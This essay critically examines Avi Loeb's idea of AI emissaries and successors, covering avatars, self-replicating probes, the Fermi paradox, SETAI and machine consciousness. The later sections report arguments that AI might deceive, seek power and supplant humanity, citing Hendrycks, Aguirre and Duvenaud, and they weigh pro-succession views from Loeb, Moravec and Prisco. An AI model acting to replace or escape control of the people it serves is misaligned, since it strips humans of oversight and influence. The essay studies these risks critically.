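Loeb's suggestion that each of us could train a technological avatar has a further problem, because a record of someone's choices does not fully determine the values behind them. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated this with two copies of a small model. They taught one copy that its cheese preferences came from a concern for affordability and the other that they came from pro-American values, then trained both on the same cheese choices. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. An avatar trained on a person's letters and purchases could similarly reproduce every choice but get the reasons wrong. The mistake would show only in new situations, which would make up most of an interstellar voyage.

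Consistency is easier to achieve. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) tracked simulated people, given value profiles from an international survey, through repeated conversations. Even in the least stable model, only 6.4 percent of the personas drifted. But the study measured drift from each persona's first two conversations, so an avatar could pass such a test by consistently expressing views that its original never held.

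Even a perfect avatar would not be the person. Someone could train one at 40 and live to 90 while it travelled, and the two would have separate experiences and could disagree. Loeb may not be claiming otherwise, since he presents avatars as monuments and says they would survive "as if" they were us. But an avatar would be an odd record, because it would keep making statements and decisions that the person never made. It would preserve the person's outlook at one date only if it stopped learning, and after a million years of further learning, most of what it contained would come from the journey.

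### If we can do it, where are the others?

Loeb reasonably infers that an older civilization may already have sent out such machines, but this raises an old objection to his proposal. If the machines work, older civilizations have had plenty of time to send them, so the machines should already be here.

The objection goes back to discussions of self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) traces the proposal to explore the galaxy with them at least to 1980 work by Robert Freitas and Frank Tipler. If the number of probes doubles with each round of copying, one probe becomes about 137 billion after only 37 rounds, more than one for each of the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars.

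Distance limits how quickly the machines could spread through the galaxy far more than copying does. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, and crossing it at 25 kilometres per second, the speed of Loeb's chemical rocket, takes about 1.2 billion years. Spending 1,000 years making copies at each of 20,000 stops would add only 20 million years. Most stars in the galaxy formed billions of years before the Sun, as Loeb stresses, so even very slow machines have had time to get here.

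Faster probes would have had far more than enough time to cross the galaxy. At 1 percent of light speed, the crossing takes 10 million years. According to IBTimes UK, a student who questioned Loeb put it at a few hundred thousand years, which is much too low. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) cites estimates of 4 million to 300 million years to fill the galaxy. Tipler concluded from the absence of such probes that humans are the only intelligent species in it.

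There are several ways to resist that conclusion:

- Carl Sagan and William Newman objected that, if growth were exponential, a single probe could turn the whole mass of the galaxy into copies of itself within 2 million years, as *Cosmological thinking* (2010) recounts. A prudent civilization might therefore never build one.
- Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that small inaccuracies build up from copy to copy until the probes break down. Each civilization would then have only a small sphere of probes around it.
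- *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) proposes that probes face survival hazards much as living species do, which would limit their spread even if some outlived their makers.

All three can explain why the solar system is empty even if the galaxy is not. But they also raise problems for Loeb's own machines. Copying errors or hazards that stopped everyone else's probes would probably stop ours too, and if other civilizations held back out of prudence, we should ask whether we ought to do the same. A paper described by Tomaswick (2026), in *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that other civilizations handed exploration over to superintelligent AI. That might explain why we have met no living visitors, but not why we have met no machines.

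### Loeb's replies

Loeb can avoid this dilemma if the machines are already here. In the 2021 column he pointed out that no telescope survey had been sensitive enough to detect sunlight reflected from an object the size of a CubeSat. He hoped the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, then under construction, could find one.

He is right about the earlier surveys, but Rubin would not do much better. A 10-centimetre cube that reflected a fifth of the light hitting it would be bright enough for a single Rubin exposure only within about the distance of the Moon, and a fast one would smear into a faint streak. If one such cube per star were drifting at random through our part of the galaxy, one would pass that close to Earth roughly once in 10²⁰ years, about ten billion times the age of the universe. Astronomers could therefore easily have missed Loeb's monuments, and they have no realistic hope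 of finding them unless the monuments are vastly more numerous or steer towards planets like ours.

The reply is less convincing for machines that reproduce, because they need raw material and would leave traces where they dug it up. Asteroids are an obvious source because their material is accessible and their gravity is weak, but spacecraft have photographed only a tiny fraction of them up close. NASA's Dawn mapped Ceres, the largest, at about 35 metres per pixel, which would show a big open-pit mine but not a small workshop. People assume that alien machines are absent, but nobody has checked very thoroughly.

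When the student asked why we see no self-replicating probes, Loeb also replied that he deals with such probes every day and that "they are called humans". Data centres use gigawatts for tasks that a brain handles on about 20 watts, so he thinks an advanced civilization might build its astronauts with synthetic biology instead of silicon, and that humans could be the result. He presents this as a possibility to explore and offers no direct evidence for it.

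The biological evidence counts strongly against the idea that anyone built humans separately from other life. We share our genetic code with bacteria and most of our DNA with other apes, and fossils connect us to earlier species. An alien engineer could at most have planted microbes billions of years ago, which would make humans a distant by-product. The reply is also hard to reconcile with choice A, in which Loeb saw no reason for attachment to terrestrial life. And if we are somebody's probes, we do not know who sent us or what they wanted, which suggests the mission has gone badly.

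### What evidence would count

Unlike a strange light or an unexplained track in the sky, a recovered object could settle whether anyone else has sent machines, if it was plainly manufactured and its isotope ratios did not match anything from the solar system. Loeb would be especially excited to find a genetic record of the senders on board. In another Scientific American column, he proposed that scientists who find a working probe first study what data it is seeking and then how it responds to our actions. A close survey of many asteroids that found no trace of mining would be evidence against self-copying visitors, but only weak evidence against a few drifting monuments.

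Whether the find was dead or working would matter a lot. Loeb expects technological debris to have built up between the stars like plastic bottles in the ocean. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) considers dead probes a less likely find, because skilled engineers would build probes that repair themselves. A dead probe would show that another civilization had launched something. To support the idea of a lasting emissary, we would need to find a machine that still did what its makers wanted after many generations of copying, and have an independent way to learn what they had wanted.

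## Whether AI should succeed humanity

Even if the machines worked and kept the values their makers gave them, people might not want them to take humanity's place. Loeb made his most direct case for succession in *Microbes, Natural Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence*, his October 2021 column in Scientific American. Its subtitle says that humanity's greatest achievement might be building its own successors.

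### The argument for succession

Loeb starts with human pride. Microbes on Mars would not hurt our self-esteem, he writes, but the wreck of a spacecraft far more advanced than ours would. He blames illusions of superiority for the Nazis' part in a war that killed more than 70 million people, over genetic differences that would look laughable next to a far more advanced civilization. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

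1. Humanity may destroy itself within centuries, for instance through another world war or climate change.
2. If it does, others will remember us only if we have already launched long-lasting relics into space.
3. AI systems will supersede natural intelligence, and in space they could last longer than stars.
4. They could take over the "flame of consciousness" from our bodies and promote our goals, as if they were our children.
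5. We should feel no nostalgia for our chemical origins or for our present stage of evolution.
6. So we should launch such systems and welcome them as our successors.

Loeb does not number his steps, and he leaves the last one mostly implicit. In steps 1 and 2 he offers a kind of insurance, something to launch in case we perish. In step 3 he predicts that AI will surpass and outlast us. Steps 4 to 6 concern value and are meant to show that succession would be a good outcome. The prediction alone cannot show this, because predicting an outcome is not the same as recommending it.

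### What the insurance would cover

The danger in step 1 is real, but the "only" in step 2 is too strong. Five NASA spacecraft are already leaving the solar system, and nothing that happens on Earth can now destroy them. The Golden Records on the two Voyagers need no power and have no parts that could stop working. After a million years, a metal disc is more likely to be readable than a computer is to start. Anyone who fears humanity will be forgotten therefore has a reason to launch more records, but needs another reason to launch AI.

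An AI could do more than a disc. It could answer questions or rebuild something that was lost, as Loeb imagined in 2020 when he proposed an archive that would print the seeds of life. But ordinary insurance pays the policyholder or the family, and if humanity dies out, a machine that carries on near another star saves nobody. Sending one is more like leaving an inheritance, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what kind of machine inherits it.

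The policy could also make the disaster more likely. Before developers could launch an AI that needs no supervision, they would have to build it on Earth, where the same independence would make it hard to control. In 2021, Loeb gave war and climate change as examples of self-inflicted catastrophe but did not include AI.

### Loeb's warnings about AI

He did warn at the end of the same column that AI systems might outsmart us "decades from now", and that "caution will be required" at that time. He then joked about how long an AI professor might keep its tenure.

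His later warnings are more urgent. In *Will ET or AI Represent Our First Encounter with Superhuman Intelligence?*, an article in The Debrief that he dates to 25 May 2024, Loeb expected people to recognize a superhuman intelligence, either extraterrestrial or artificial, within the coming decade. He added that we must make sure not to end up on the "menu" of either.

Loeb's plainest caution is that it will be "essential for us as a species to maintain superiority". In the same sentence, he predicted that AI would show us that we are "not the pinnacle of creation". Curiosmos repeats the caution, but it comes from an earlier article that the Lifeboat Foundation excerpted, *AI Is Actually a Form of ‘Alien Intelligence,’ Harvard Professor Claims*, whose headline continues "And It Will Surpass Humans". Loeb apparently said it to the reporter, who discusses his blog post separately.

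Loeb expects AI to surpass human intelligence, so his call for us to keep our "superiority" makes more sense if he means authority. People would then stay in charge of the machines, but he does not explain how.

The warnings could be reconciled with the 2021 column if people stayed in charge on Earth and machines inherited the rest. This suits much of what Loeb has written, since his successors live in places where people cannot. But launching a copy of an AI does not remove the original from Earth. Loeb also argues, in The Debrief's *Will Contact With Non-Human Intelligence Involve Aliens or AI?*, that an alien probe's power supply would limit its intelligence, and the same must hold for ours. At Earth's distance from a Sun-like star, one face of a 10-centimetre CubeSat, covered in good solar cells, would produce about 4 watts, a fifth of what a human brain uses. Fold-out panels would produce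 more, but a data centre can draw gigawatts. The AI most capable of outsmarting us would therefore stay here, while the one travelling between the stars would not be very intelligent, at least until it had built itself something bigger.

A cleaner solution is for the machine to remain an emissary while people exist and become their successor only if they die out. The insurance claim requires no more than this, and people could keep authority over AI in the meantime. But this solution gives up most of the value claim, because succession would then be a consolation after a disaster, which few people would call humanity's greatest achievement.

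Such an arrangement would not ensure that the machines go on promoting our goals. In the Debrief column about aliens and AI, Loeb stresses that AI is made of silicon and sends signals at the speed of light, and he calls it an "alien" intelligence. He writes that training and supervision can align it with people for now, but that in the long run this may be like "putting lipstick on a pig". The emissary would travel for billions of years, so if he is right about alignment, it will arrive as an alien intelligence even though humans built it.

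Aguirre (2023), a physicist like Loeb, sees the same danger but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues against creating AI as a new species that supplants us. He points out that developers cannot reliably determine what the most powerful AI systems will do to achieve their objectives, and that nobody can read the systems' reasons from the enormous sets of numbers inside them.

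### A search for machine civilizations

On 13 September 2026 Loeb extended the idea of succession to extraterrestrial civilizations. He proposed a new field, the Search for Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence (SETAI), according to Portal Vigília's *Avi Loeb propõe trocar SETI por SETAI* (2026). He began with recent alarm about AI on Earth, including a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development of the most advanced systems. If a species builds an AI far more capable than itself soon after inventing radio and computers, its biological phase will be very short by astronomical standards. Its original members might die out, lose importance or live on beside machines that run most of the civilization. Traditional searches for radio signals would then target a stage that is nearly always over.

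The reasoning depends on how long the machines last. If a civilization with technology spends *B* years in its biological phase and *M* years as machines, the chance of finding it in the biological phase at a random moment is *B*/(*B* + *M*). The astronomer Michael Garrett estimates that this biological phase lasts about 100 to 200 years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024). If *B* is 200 years and the machines last a million years, the chance is about 0.02 percent. If the machines last only 200 years, the chance is 50 percent, and radio astronomers are right to search for biological civilizations.

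Loeb also thinks that SETAI might explain why we haven't heard from anyone. Advanced AI may not be curious about us or want company, and it may communicate in ways we cannot detect. He mentions gravitational waves and even dark matter, though there is no evidence that anyone could build such technology. Centauri Dreams objects that machines able to spread between the stars should produce visible signs of their own.

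Loeb has given these machines different motives at different times. In *Social Distancing on a Cosmic Scale* (Scientific American, September 2020), he expected the ultimate technological intelligence to build itself an "artificial heaven" and stay at home, because the outside world is dangerous and boring. A year later, he described AI systems roaming the galaxy. Both are conceivable, but the first kind of AI would be poorly suited to serving as humanity's emissary.

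Others suggested before Loeb that biological intelligence is a passing stage, and the same idea appears in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. But nobody has observed a transition to machine intelligence anywhere, and the only technological civilization we know of has not completed one. SETAI is a reasonable bet on what to look for, but Loeb inferred the supposed machine civilizations from us, so using them as evidence that our own succession is normal would be circular.

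### Why lasting longest is not enough

In the 2021 column, Loeb calls AI systems that outlive the stars "the ultimate winners of Darwin's survival of the fittest". But outliving humanity would not show that AI should succeed it. In biology, fitness means success at surviving and reproducing in a given environment, and many parasites have it. Loeb himself says a few paragraphs earlier that microbes, or crocodiles in the swamps of another planet, might survive longer than self-proclaimed intelligent species like ours, and he does not conclude that the future should belong to them.

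Loeb's remark about nostalgia has a similar gap. Nobody misses the chemical soup in which life began, but unlike the soup, people alive today have experiences and plans, and they can object to being replaced.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks sees the same Darwinian process as a threat. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection works on anything that varies, passes on its traits and spreads at different rates depending on them, and that AI systems meet these conditions. Companies and armies compete, so they will adopt the systems that give them an advantage and copy the ones that do well. Hendrycks expects this to favour AI that takes over human roles, deceives others and gains power, even if no developer wants those traits. A system that spends effort on protecting people is at a disadvantage against one that does not. Selection would therefore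 tend to produce successors without the concern for humans that might have made them welcome.

A good objection to this is that much of AI development resembles breeding more than wild evolution, and breeders can select for gentleness, as they did with dogs. Developers discard models that behave badly, and customers avoid products that harm them. Hendrycks replies in effect that competition weakens this control, because whoever keeps people involved in every decision falls behind. The outcome on Earth is uncertain, and he proposes safeguards such as careful design of an AI's motivations, limits on its actions and institutions that reward cooperation. The objection mostly fails for an interstellar voyage, because there are no people on board to do the selecting.

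Succession on Earth does not require an attack by the machines either. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* reports that the computer scientist David Duvenaud worries AI will quietly outcompete people in every part of society while AI companies concentrate on preventing a takeover. Loeb advises being careful once AI outsmarts us, but if people lose influence one job and one institution at a time, there may be no obvious moment to start.

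In The Debrief's *Wish Upon a Star*, Loeb imagines avatars migrating to a cluster of galaxies before the universe's expansion carries its fuel out of reach. The Virgo cluster is 54 million light-years away, a trip of 270 million years at 20 percent of light speed. He says the fuel would keep "us" warm, although he expects the descendants who arrive to be AI systems. He suggests they might look through photo albums billions of years old and reminisce about the Milky Way. Here he assumes that the AI systems would be conscious and able to enjoy the pictures.

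### The flame of consciousness

Loeb told an interviewer, in remarks that Curiosmos repeats, that AI systems with more parameters than the human brain will show the qualities we call free will and consciousness. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which Loeb compares with the connections between brain cells. In his November 2021 essay *AI Science*, he called our supposed uniqueness in intelligence and consciousness an illusion. According to Science Times' *Harvard Professor Says We Might Encounter Superhuman Intelligence on Earth* (2024), he thinks consciousness emerges in any cognitive system above a certain complexity, and he sees advanced AI as a way to test this.

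He may be right that a silicon machine could be conscious. If consciousness results from what brain cells do, a machine that did the same things might have it too. But how the parts are connected seems to matter more than how many there are. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious.

It is also unclear how Loeb's test would work. A language model learns from text in which people constantly describe their feelings, so it could describe feelings fluently whether or not it had any. Passing a threshold number of parameters would show only that the system was large. To test for consciousness, researchers would need a method that does not rely on what the system says, and they have not agreed on one.

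The "transfer" of the flame is a separate claim with even less support. A candle that lights another keeps its own flame. An avatar would likewise exist alongside its original, so at most it would have a consciousness of its own.

This uncertainty matters more for successors than for emissaries. If AI astronauts feel nothing, they can still explore, and people at home can enjoy the discoveries. But if humanity is gone and the machines feel nothing, nothing in the galaxy's future is good or bad for them. Replacing people means exchanging minds we know to be conscious for ones that may not be, a risk avoided by sending machines while people live on.

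### The case for welcoming machine descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a fuller case than Loeb's in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that humans inherit both genes and culture, and that culture has long changed much faster. Intelligent machines would inherit our culture and carry it further than our bodies allow. Like ordinary children, they would eventually go their own way while their parents faded away. Moravec thought little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us and would have reasons to.

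Moravec also described how a mind might move into a computer. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake, measures a thin layer of brain tissue and writes a program that simulates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation. When the patient can no longer tell them apart, the surgeon removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the simulation is complete. Moravec believed the patient would survive, because he saw a person as a pattern that can continue in a different material.

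Moravec's procedure at least fills the gap in Loeb's metaphor, since there is never a second person left behind. It doesn't prove that experience survives, because an accurate simulation would make the patient report that nothing had changed even if the experience were fading with each layer. Loeb's avatars would also be made differently, by training a machine to share someone's outlook rather than copying the workings of a brain, as Moravec's surgeon does.

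In *The elephant at Starbase* (Mindplex, 2025), the writer and space enthusiast Giulio Prisco argues that superintelligent AI will very likely build the interstellar civilization that many people hope to build themselves. He calls filling the universe with superintelligent consciousness our "cosmic destiny and duty". He sees no important difference between natural and artificial, since AI emerges through us and we are part of nature. He argues that to make peace with being left behind, we should learn to see our "mind children" (Moravec's phrase) as persons and as part of future humanity, just like our organic grandchildren. He suggests starting on the Moon, where people could look up and think of the robots working there as their representatives and friends.

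That might well change how people feel about robots, but needing to make peace with something is not evidence about what it is. People grow fond of cars and stuffed animals too. The duty Prisco describes also depends on the machines being conscious.

If the machines were conscious and lived well, someone on Prisco's side could say that preferring humans merely because they are human is a prejudice of the sort Loeb condemned at the start of his column. This seems to me the best argument for welcoming AI successors. It is a good reason to treat such machines decently and perhaps to be glad that they exist, but it does not show that they should replace anyone. Parents can welcome a child without agreeing to disappear, and a rule against prejudice protects existing people as well as newcomers.

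### People and machines together

Outright succession by AI was a minority position even among the six space enthusiasts who spoke at a conference that Prisco helped organize in July 2025. Only the physicist Frank Tipler clearly wanted to leave space expansion to AI. Stefano Vaj proposed widening the idea of humanity to include AI, and the other four accepted a large role for machines but insisted that biological humans remain essential. The views of such a group are weak evidence of what the public wants.

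Paul Gilster, who runs Centauri Dreams, takes a similar middle view in *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025). He writes that robots and AI will reach any new place first, but that perhaps with their help people will one day get to Proxima Centauri. He draws on Robin Wordsworth, a planetary scientist at Harvard who wants to extend the whole biosphere into space, starting with enclosed habitats on the Moon, Mars or water-rich asteroids. Wordsworth notes that a person in an industrialized country typically depends on 3 to 10 hectares of land, while the International Space Station has about the internal volume of a Boeing 747. Machines would have to help make up that difference before many people could follow them.

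Gilster expects people to need machine crew members so advanced that we accept them as a new species, an offshoot of our own. We may never know whether they are conscious, and he doesn't think it matters. He may be right when it comes to working together, since people cooperate with animals whose inner lives they barely understand. One of his readers objected that an AI should never act as our ambassador, however devoted to humanity it might be. Another asked whether that would still hold if biological humans could never make the trip.

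Gilster's plan keeps more of what people value than Loeb's does, because the machines would prepare a place for humans as well as for themselves. It also requires more of the machines, because they would still have to want humans to join them after what might be decades or centuries alone at another star.
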